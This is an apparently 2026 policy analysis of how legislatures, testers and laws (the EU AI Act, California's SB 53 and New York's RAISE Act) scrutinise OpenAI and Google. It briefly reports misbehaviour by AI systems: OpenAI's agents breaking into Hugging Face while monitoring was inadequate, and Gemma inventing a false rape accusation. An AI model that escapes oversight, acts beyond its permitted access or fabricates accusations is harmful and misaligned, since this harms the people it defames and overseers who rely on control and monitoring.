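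OpenAI replied on 31 July, almost two weeks early. According to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), it said it had consulted more than 100 outside experts about the risks of its GPT-4o model. It also reaffirmed the computing pledge, but said the promised fifth of its computing power was for safety work across the whole company and had never been meant for a single team. It said it had released most former employees from the agreements and removed the terms from its standard exit papers.

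Outsiders can tell that OpenAI acted on the question about government testing. The day after the reply, Altman announced that the company was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next major model. OpenAI and the institute signed the agreement that August, and the institute tested OpenAI's o1 before the full version came out in December. If OpenAI had broken its promise, the institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could have said so.

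There is no such witness for the computing pledge. OpenAI has not published figures that would show whether it kept the pledge, and its broader definition of safety made the pledge easier to keep. For example, work on content filters for ChatGPT might count as safety, though it has little to do with controlling very capable models. The senators could have asked which projects OpenAI counted and how much computing power each had used so far.

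The reply also left doubts about employees. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to OpenAI that same week to ask how many had sought the company's permission to raise concerns with federal authorities. He wanted an answer by 15 August. Only OpenAI's records could show how it had used contract clauses restricting such disclosures, even if it had since removed them.

### Asking the minister instead

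The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee responded to the Hugging Face breach by writing to the British government rather than to OpenAI. On 4 September 2026 its chair, Chi Onwurah, sent Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, the letter published as House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). The second half concerns a possible conflict of interest at a public research agency. The first half asks four questions about the breach and requests a reply by 18 September:

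- What did the incident imply for Britain's approach to AI safety?
- What reporting requirements applied to such incidents, and were they adequate?
- What had the government discussed with developers about containing their models, and how confident was it in their tests?
- Were voluntary commitments still sufficient, or was the government considering new legal duties?

Three days later Narayan made a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), about incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. He judged that existing good practice in security, together with comprehensive monitoring, "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". He also announced £115 million for two programmes, one of which will build a government team to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

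The statement answers Onwurah's first question at some length but mostly leaves the others unanswered. It mentions no duty to report an incident like this one. Narayan did not say whether he trusted the developers' tests, and on new duties he offered only to consider clearer or stronger protections through cybersecurity rules and guidance. According to Liam Byrne, the government was still undecided in mid-October.

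Even so, the approach has advantages. Onwurah did not need to reach anyone in San Francisco, and Narayan must answer to Parliament for as long as he is a minister. He can also speak about AISI, which had just had its own incident. But his statement seems to add nothing to what the company had already published about the OpenAI breach.

On 4 August, US Senator Warner and four other Democratic senators also questioned the Trump administration about its standards for judging whether a new model threatens national security (Office of Sen. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The text from the Office of Sen. Gillibrand (2026) cites the OpenAI breach as a reason why the government "cannot be passive". It also discusses the Commerce Department's decision in June to restrict two Anthropic models, which the department had done little to explain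 publicly. An answer could have shown the senators what officials knew about the models and how they used that knowledge.

### Google's late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google has received fewer letters about frontier safety than OpenAI, and the best-known letter to Google came from Britain. On 25 March 2025 the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card. It published a short card about three weeks later and a fuller one towards the end of April, so people used the model for a month without being able to read how Google had tested it for dangerous abilities.

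In August 2025, 60 British MPs and peers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking promises it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Companies there had agreed to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to explain what part governments and other outsiders played in assessing them. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter, and the signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a campaigner for children's rights online.

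The parliamentarians asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a safety report on a fixed timetable for every release, and to name the government agencies and other outsiders who test each model, with the dates. The first request mattered because Google had called the March version "experimental" and said that full documentation would follow when the model became generally available. A company that had promised to publish a report at release could use such a label to postpone it, even though the public was already using the model.

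Google replied in a statement to TIME, which had reported the letter. A spokesperson said that the company was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that AISI and other outside testers had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5. In the statement, Google did not accept the proposed definition of deployment or commit to a timetable.

Google and the parliamentarians could both claim to be right, because the Seoul commitments set no deadline for publication and allowed companies to withhold sensitive commercial information. The letter did not come from a committee, so Google risked only bad publicity by giving a general answer. A select committee could have asked AISI's parent department when the institute received the model and compared the date with 25 March. Google published a safety report for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the same month it released the model.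 The letter may have helped, but European rules on documenting such models had also taken effect in August.

### Senator Blackburn and Gemma

Senator Marsha Blackburn got a much faster result from her letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. She wrote on 30 October 2025, the day after a Google vice president testified about false statements by the company's AI. When a user asked Gemma, a family of smaller models that Google offers to developers, whether Blackburn had ever been accused of rape, it generated a false accusation and links that did not support it. She called this defamation and told Google to shut Gemma down until the company could control it.

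Blackburn also asked Google to explain, by 6 November, how Gemma came to generate the claim, what the company had done to prevent political bias, which safeguards had failed and how it would stop a repeat. These were reasonable questions about testing and security, and an answer might have shown, for example, whether Google had measured before releasing the model how often Gemma invented accusations against real people.

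Within two days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models. It said it had seen non-developers using Gemma there to ask factual questions, a use it had never intended. Google's statement did not explain the false accusation, and no written answer to Blackburn's questions is public.

The withdrawal was also narrower than she had demanded. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's API, and anyone who had downloaded the weights Google published could keep running it.

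## Information from employees and outside testers

A company decides what to leave out when it answers questions about itself. Legislators can check its account with sources that do not speak for it, though each knows only part of what happened. These sources are current and former employees, and the nonprofits and government institutes that test models.

| Source | What they may know first-hand | What they usually cannot know |
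|---|---|---|
| Current employee | Recent incidents, internal warnings, unreleased models | Decisions taken above them or in other teams |
| Former employee | How the company worked until they left | Anything that has happened since |
| Nonprofit tester | How a model behaved in tests, and any records the developer shared | What the developer held back |
| Government testing institute | The same, perhaps with classified information about threats | Models that the developer never submitted |

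Current employees tend to be the best informed, but they also have the most to lose by speaking out, so much of what legislators hear in public comes from former employees.

### Former OpenAI researchers before MPs and senators

On 13 October 2026 the House of Commons business committee heard from four researchers before it questioned the companies. Three, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, had worked at OpenAI. Koopman reported that Kokotajlo had resigned after concluding that the company would not behave responsibly. Kokotajlo told MPs that he had felt pressure to "mince my words a bit" in public and that some internal research and forecasts had been blocked from publication. Adler described resistance inside OpenAI to calling its technology "dangerous".

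The claim about unpublished research is the most useful of these because MPs can follow it up. They could ask Kokotajlo for titles and approximate dates, then ask OpenAI for the papers. Adler's remark about the company's culture is harder to test, and he acknowledged that the culture may have changed since he left in late 2024. Kokotajlo left in April 2024. Neither man was at OpenAI when its agents broke into Hugging Face, so they know little more about that than other well-informed outsiders.

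Two weeks earlier, Kokotajlo had testified to the Senate subcommittee whose chair, Josh Hawley, was investigating the breach. He told senators that forecasting had been part of his job at OpenAI and that he had resigned partly to speak more freely (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He estimated a chance of about 50 per cent that AI companies would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028. For evidence about current conditions, he quoted a statement by Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, that was already public, though he could explain to senators why it mattered.

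Former staff are also more willing than company witnesses to estimate the danger. Gioino (2026) reports in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* that at a New York City Council hearing on 5 October, former insiders warned that humanity could lose control of AI, while witnesses from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta could not say how large the risk was. The former insiders' estimates may be inaccurate, so legislators should treat them as expert opinion and look elsewhere for facts about particular models.

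They should also be careful not to count the same witness twice. Kokotajlo spoke in Washington and London within a fortnight. openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #24 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics* lists an AI researcher named Adler, probably the same one, as a witness before a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. Similar warnings to three legislatures may therefore come from only two people.

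### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. The three published an open letter on 8 October, and OpenAI replied the next day.

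OpenAI said an investigation had found that the dismissed safety researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Chan (2026) noted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company gave no more specific reason.

The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, the nonprofit it had brought in to investigate the breach, even though talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also feared that what the company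 said about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Sam Altman about the dismissals. According to Constantin's summary of their letter, OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, another nonprofit that took part in the investigation. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

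Both accounts could be partly right. Balesni seems to have removed what he considered sensitive before sharing something, and OpenAI may have had a different view of what was sensitive. Disappearing messages are consistent with hiding a leak, but many people in the field use them routinely. The best evidence would be OpenAI's written policy, its instructions to staff about METR, and any surviving messages. The company's explanation would look weaker if the policy was vague or if managers had tolerated similar conduct before the breach.

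The legislators asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to an oversight body. In all, they sent 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November, and wanted Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information.

Their letter also shows what insiders can contribute. It cites a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. If the report is accurate, it is evidence of how the company weighed safety against speed, which a technical account of the attack could easily omit.

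### The law on talking to a legislature

An employee who wants to approach a legislator may have a contract that forbids it and an employer that can fire them.

Under exit agreements that OpenAI abandoned in 2024, departing staff could lose equity they had already earned if they criticised the company. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he believed that this would cost him about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. According to Longterm Wiki, a senator wrote a letter in August 2024 about whistleblowers' complaints to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from going to regulators.

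Companies still use ordinary confidentiality clauses, and have good reasons to. A witness subpoenaed by a committee has a much stronger defence against a breach-of-contract claim than one who volunteers. Threatening a witness to keep them from testifying to Congress can also be a crime. But neither rule gives a dismissed employee a straightforward way to get the job back.

Federal whistleblower law consists of separate statutes for particular industries and kinds of wrongdoing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who tell a member of Congress about suspected fraud against shareholders. Google's staff have this protection, and OpenAI's would generally gain it when the company lists its shares. The protection does not cover a report that a model is dangerous unless the employee also suspects such fraud. Another federal law gives people immunity for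 disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law.

The main gap is that whistleblower laws generally protect reports of illegal conduct, but few laws govern how a company tests a frontier model. An engineer may therefore see something very dangerous that is legal. In June 2024, 13 people from the industry made this argument in an open letter. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* describes them all as former OpenAI employees, but some still worked there and two came from Google DeepMind.

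Employees of federal contractors have somewhat better protection. They may tell a member of Congress about a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even if no one has broken a law. OpenAI and Google both have federal contracts, but either company would probably argue that the danger must be connected to its government work. That might exclude a danger found while testing an unreleased commercial model, and few employees would want to risk their careers on a court rejecting the company's argument.

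The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would close much of the gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties, and two House members, one from each party, introduced a companion bill. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report either of two things:

- a security lapse that could let foreigners acquire advanced AI technology, for example by theft;
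- a violation of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

The bill would expressly protect reports to members and committees of Congress. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and, if the department took too long, sue in federal court for reinstatement and double back pay. Employers could not use a contract to waive these rights. The bill has not become law and will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless this Congress passes it first, though its sponsors could reintroduce it in the next Congress.

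California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids frontier AI developers to punish or gag certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". That means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Staff may also report violations of the law. The largest developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made a report monthly updates on their response. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

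The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who happens to find a problem may not qualify. It also covers only disclosures to California's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with power to investigate. METR and Redwood are not on this list. A congressional committee is arguably a federal authority, but the law does not specify this.

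The three researchers OpenAI dismissed would struggle to claim protection under SB 53 if the company fired them for what they said to an outside nonprofit. The federal bill has the same limit. If they had taken the same concerns to a House committee, that bill would have protected them, provided they reasonably believed the danger was serious enough. Legislators who want staff to speak openly to independent testers would need to add those testers to the list of covered recipients and set a rule for what staff may share.

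Google DeepMind's London staff can use an 1892 British statute that makes it an offence to punish a witness for evidence given in good faith to a parliamentary committee, which is more than American law offers. General employment law also protects workers who report a danger to health or safety, even when nobody has broken the law. However, the rules on reporting directly to an MP depend on an official list of regulators and subjects, and Britain has no regulator for frontier AI. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed insufficient whistleblower protection among the ten gaps it identified.

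### METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate the breach, and METR published its findings in late August 2026, around when OpenAI released its own report. Neither nonprofit had legal power to demand logs or question engineers. They could examine what OpenAI agreed to provide, and they depended on staff such as Korbak to explain it.

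Solender and Curi (2026), in *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*, described the investigation as "incomplete and limited in scope". Casar pointed out to OpenAI that METR had listed "whether this was part of a broader pattern" as an open question, a limit that matters particularly to legislators. Settling that question would require a search of the company's records for other cases, because even a careful study of one breach could not answer it.

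OpenAI carried out such a search itself and disclosed four more incidents on 16 October. METR had asked the right question, but the public got part of the answer seven weeks later, from the company under investigation. Nobody outside OpenAI has been able to confirm that the list is complete.

The investigation is still useful. METR and Redwood have specialists who can interpret the behaviour of AI agents, which congressional staff mostly cannot do, and neither organisation helped design the safeguards that failed. Their findings also give a committee something to compare with OpenAI's account. But a company that cites an outside investigation, as OpenAI did in its reply to House Democrats, should also be able to say what it refused to show the investigators.

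In 2027 a committee could ask METR that question directly, and subpoena its notes if necessary. A confidentiality agreement would not excuse METR from answering, although OpenAI might go to court to block a demand for its records held by a third party. The committee should also consider that developers might be less candid with METR if they expected everything they shared to reach Congress. A sensible first request would be a list of what METR had asked to see and not received, which would reveal no secrets and take an hour to compile.

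Another weakness is that outside researchers usually arrive only after something has gone wrong, according to *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal. The proposal recommends placing independent examiners inside AI companies, as the US government does at large banks and nuclear power plants. Examiners in OpenAI's offices in May 2026 might not have understood the first warning signs any better than its own staff did, but they could have reported them to someone outside the company.

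### What government testers see, and what they can tell legislators

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) often tests models before their release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), who generally admire its work, report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities this way. But AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In July 2025, OpenAI signed a memorandum with the British government that promised closer cooperation with AISI but is expressly voluntary and not legally binding. Google DeepMind agreed to a research partnership with the institute in December 2025.

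Developers have withheld models before. In May 2024 a Commons committee found that the institute had been unable to test some models before release, despite the companies' agreement at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the committee wanted the next government to name any developer that refused and publish the developer's reasons. This would have cost almost nothing and required no new law. Two and a half years later, MPs on the business committee still listed the lack of a power to obtain models as a gap.

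In September 2026 the White House interrupted AISI's access to American models by asking OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. The administration wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, added that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

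*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 12 October 2026) reported that the administration had dropped its request after 17 days, and that developers could again give Britain early access without displeasing President Trump. The episode showed that AISI depends on the goodwill of a foreign government as well as that of the companies. A British law requiring access would help with models released in Britain, but it would be harder to enforce against an unreleased model in California, especially if Washington told the developer not to cooperate.

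AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI's 2024 agreement with CAISI provides for joint research and access to major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind signed an agreement in May 2026. These agreements are also voluntary, but a company that wants US government contracts and favorable treatment has more reason to satisfy CAISI than AISI.

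An institute that tests a model can learn how it behaves under the institute's test conditions, but may not learn other things legislators want to know, such as who approved the release or how often earlier versions misbehaved inside the company. The institute may also lack time to test thoroughly if the developer supplies the model shortly before launch.

AISI's findings reach Parliament mostly in general form. In his September statement to MPs, Narayan cited the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. This helps MPs judge how urgently a law is needed, but it doesn't identify any company or failed safeguard. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, appeared before the business committee on 13 October. But civil servants give evidence on behalf of ministers, and a minister can tell them to withhold commercially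 sensitive results. MPs would then need the minister's agreement to see the results in confidence.

Congress is better placed because American freedom of information law, which lets the Commerce Department keep companies' trade secrets from the public, gives it no authority to keep them from Congress. In practice, departments apply this to committees and their chairs, and treat other members more like the public. From January, a Democratic chair could ask CAISI for its results on a particular OpenAI or Google model and subpoena the department if it refused. The Trump administration could still delay or claim executive privilege, so a friendly agreement with the department would probably be faster.

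### Objections to this evidence

Companies can fairly object that employees who speak out are not a representative sample, although the companies' own witnesses are not one either. People who resign over safety are likely to be more worried than colleagues who stay, and their later work can depend on the issue. Kokotajlo now runs a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, and Adler co-founded an organisation concerned with AI standards. Committees therefore have good reason to discount these employees' sweeping judgements about a company's culture. Bias matters much less when an employee identifies a dated email or a failed test, because a committee can ask for the document.

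Critics of OpenAI tend to understate the problem of hindsight. A company with thousands of staff receives many warnings, and after any accident someone can find one that seems to have predicted it. To judge whether executives were negligent in ignoring two employees, legislators would want to know how many similar warnings they received, how many proved groundless, and what the company would have had to give up to act on them. Only OpenAI has that information. But these warnings are harder to dismiss as lucky guesses, because they reportedly concerned inadequate monitoring, which is close to what later went wrong, and the executives reportedly responded by citing a deadline instead of a technical reason.

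Disclosure can expose trade secrets or help an attacker, and an employee may misjudge what is safe to share. These risks are a reason to give staff a secure way to reach a committee, with a lawyer and a technical adviser to remove dangerous details, rather than let the employer alone decide what to disclose. Without such a channel, a worried engineer may go to a journalist, over whom the company has even less control.

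The hardest objection to answer is that this information depends on goodwill. A tester that criticises a developer too sharply may lose access to its next model, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a mild report reflects a safe model or a cautious tester. It is encouraging that METR has been willing to list open questions and that employees have spoken publicly despite the dismissals. But a committee cannot detect when an employee decides to say nothing or a tester decides not to ask for a log.

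## Laws and government controls aimed at frontier developers

The European Union and California now require frontier developers to publish safety documents and report certain accidents, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027. Companies that don't comply risk a fine, whereas METR and AISI depend on a developer's consent. Only the EU's regulator can examine a model itself or order a company to withdraw it. The United States has no comparable federal law, but in June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and got OpenAI to limit the first release of one of its models.

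### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, and for the products that companies build on them. The strictest model rules apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning they are capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform. The leading models from OpenAI and Google are well above that threshold. A developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will.

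Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training material. It must also adopt a copyright policy, tell businesses that build on the model about its abilities and limits, and keep technical documentation that the Commission's AI Office can request. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also test it, including by simulating attacks, reduce the risks it finds, and protect the model against theft.

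The provider of such a model must also report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The act counts an incident as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

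A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can meet these duties. OpenAI and Google both signed it that summer, although Google warned that the act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. Meta refused to sign. The code is voluntary, but a company that follows it can more simply show that it complies with the act. Signatories send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model's risks. The code also sets deadlines for a first report of a serious incident, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved: two days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

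Most of this information goes to the AI Office and stays there. Companies need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only when doing so helps assess or reduce systemic risk. Members of the European Parliament can ask the Commission what it has learned, but officials must protect trade secrets when they answer.

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It now has four powers over a developer:

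1. It can demand documents and information.
2. It can evaluate a model, with outside experts if it wishes, when the documents are not enough to judge compliance or when it is investigating a systemic risk. It can ask for access through the interface that customers' programs use, or for the source code.
3. It can require the company to comply with the act, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
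4. It can fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Alphabet's revenue in 2025 was just over $400 billion, so its maximum fine would be about $12 billion. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing access or supplying misleading information, even if the model proves harmless. A parliamentary committee has no comparable penalty to use when Google gives it a vague answer.

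No fine or withdrawal order against OpenAI or Google under these rules was public by early December 2026. Four months is too short to conclude much, because the Commission took about two years to fine the social network X in the first case it opened under the EU's Digital Services Act.

The act's main weakness as a means of scrutinising AI development is its limited coverage of unreleased models. Most duties depend on a developer placing a model on the EU market, and the act's introductory text suggests that purely internal use can fall outside the rules. The Commission's guidelines partly address this by treating a model's life as starting with its main training run, but this helps more with models that will later go on sale than with those a company keeps for itself.

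### California's SB 53

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required yearly outside audits of the leading developers and a means of shutting their models down. A year later Newsom signed another Wiener bill, SB 53. It left out both requirements, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue and include OpenAI and Google. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year and explain any significant change within 30 days. With each new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarises their assessments of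 catastrophic risk and describes how much outside evaluators were involved.

SB 53 goes further than the EU act in regulating developers' internal use of their models. The framework must cover risks from that use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential, and the office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, so an Assembly committee is unlikely to see them.

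Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office may pass incident reports to the state legislature, but it has no power to inspect a model, question engineers or stop a release. If a large developer breaks the law, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

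The duty to follow the published framework may matter more than the size of the penalty, because it turns a company's own promise into a legal obligation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, tried to invoke this duty, alleging that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also act on their own over long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. A company that drafts its own obligations can word them vaguely, which makes such challenges hard to win.

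Seven months after SB 53 took effect, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said at a hearing on 10 August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with" the law. The state can see whether a company has published a framework, but it would need an investigation, a whistleblower or an audit to find out whether the company follows it.

### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

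Before the RAISE Act took effect, New York amended it to resemble California's law. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. They must also register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and that office can make further rules. In California, the Department of Technology recommends updates to the legislature, so New York may be quicker to correct a gap.

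| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Developers of similar models with more than $500 million in revenue |
| What they must publish | A summary of training material | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | A safety framework, and a report with each new model |
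| Deadline for reporting an incident | "Without undue delay"; two to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours |
| What the authority can inspect or order | Documents, the model and its source code; changes, restriction or withdrawal | No inspection of models and no power to stop a release | No inspection of models and no power to stop a release |
| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
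| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. From 2028 they must also undergo an independent audit every year, which neither of the other states requires. An auditor could check whether OpenAI or Google had followed its framework, which Bauer-Kahan could not determine. How useful the audits are will depend on how much the companies have to show the auditors.

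How useful these laws are will also depend on who sees the information they produce. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) criticises state laws that restrict agencies from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of models. It warns that Illinois may make poor use of what it collects, leaving information "locked away in a state agency in Illinois". Congress could presumably ask the companies for the same documents, but it would first have to know that they existed.

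President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 intended to curb state regulation of AI. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so state AI laws stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

### Federal control without a licensing law

At the federal level, Trump began by asking for cooperation. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which he signed on 2 June, instructs agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and officials choose together. These partners receive the model early, so the public could wait considerably longer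 than 30 days.

The order sets no penalty for declining. It also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or advance clearance. That limit applies only to that section, so the Commerce Department could still use powers it already had under other laws.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the department did so, ordering Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Export control law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises an article by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, explains that Anthropic had to withdraw the models from everyone because it had no way to check the nationality of all its users. The White House called the restrictions "a last resort", according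 to CEPA, a foreign policy think tank.

The department lifted the order after eighteen days, on 30 June, in a letter from the commerce secretary to the company (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). Anthropic could have done little in court to end the order sooner, because Congress exempted most decisions under the main export control statute from the usual rules that let companies challenge an agency's reasoning before a judge.

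OpenAI had told the government about its plans for GPT-5.6 and shown it what the models could do. On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release the models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI said it did not think this process should become "the long-term default", but that going along with it was the best way to reach wider release (RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026)). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

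### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) listed basic facts about the administration's AI framework that remained secret, including which models it covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

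In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues at greater length that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. The government showed with Anthropic that it could take a model off the market. Two weeks later it asked OpenAI to hold one back, OpenAI agreed, and officials then decided when the wider launch could go ahead. A company in that position will probably treat a request as an order. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review.

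People with very different politics agree about the licensing. After the GPT-5.6 announcement, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called the June order a "de facto involuntary" approval system. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute said in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* that the administration was heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than its predecessor's policy.

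The administration, by contrast, presents the order as a way to promote innovation and strengthen cybersecurity (The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026)) and stresses that companies' participation is voluntary. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports this emphasis but heads its own discussion "The not-so 'voluntary' pre-release review".

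Some evidence supports the administration's side. A licensing system normally applies to everyone, but according to Lawfare, the government reportedly had no plans to put similar export controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. The Defense Department was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military contracts, so the June order may have been partly a way to punish Anthropic, which would make it weaker evidence of a general licensing system. But that explanation could hardly have reassured OpenAI, since a company that fears retaliation has as much reason to comply as one that needs a licence.

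The GPT-5.6 release is the better evidence for Conner's view. OpenAI wanted to release a finished product, waited because officials asked it to, and released it after they agreed. In practice this was prior approval, though it covered only one release and lasted less than two weeks. Unlike under the licensing agency that Altman proposed to senators in 2023, no law sets out what a developer must prove or lets it appeal.

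Legal commentators at Just Security argued that judges would quickly block a compulsory permit system that Congress had not authorised. They are probably right about an open attempt to create one, but a company that agrees to a government request has no order to challenge in court.

### What the administration has withheld

On 4 August officials went through the finished framework with leading AI companies at the White House and said they would not publish it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among those present. Google is also among the companies allowed to know the details, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. Sources told Solender and Curi that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and excludes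 open models, whose weights anyone can download. It apparently does not define "state-of-the-art" clearly, so companies that were not at the meeting have trouble knowing whether it covers them.

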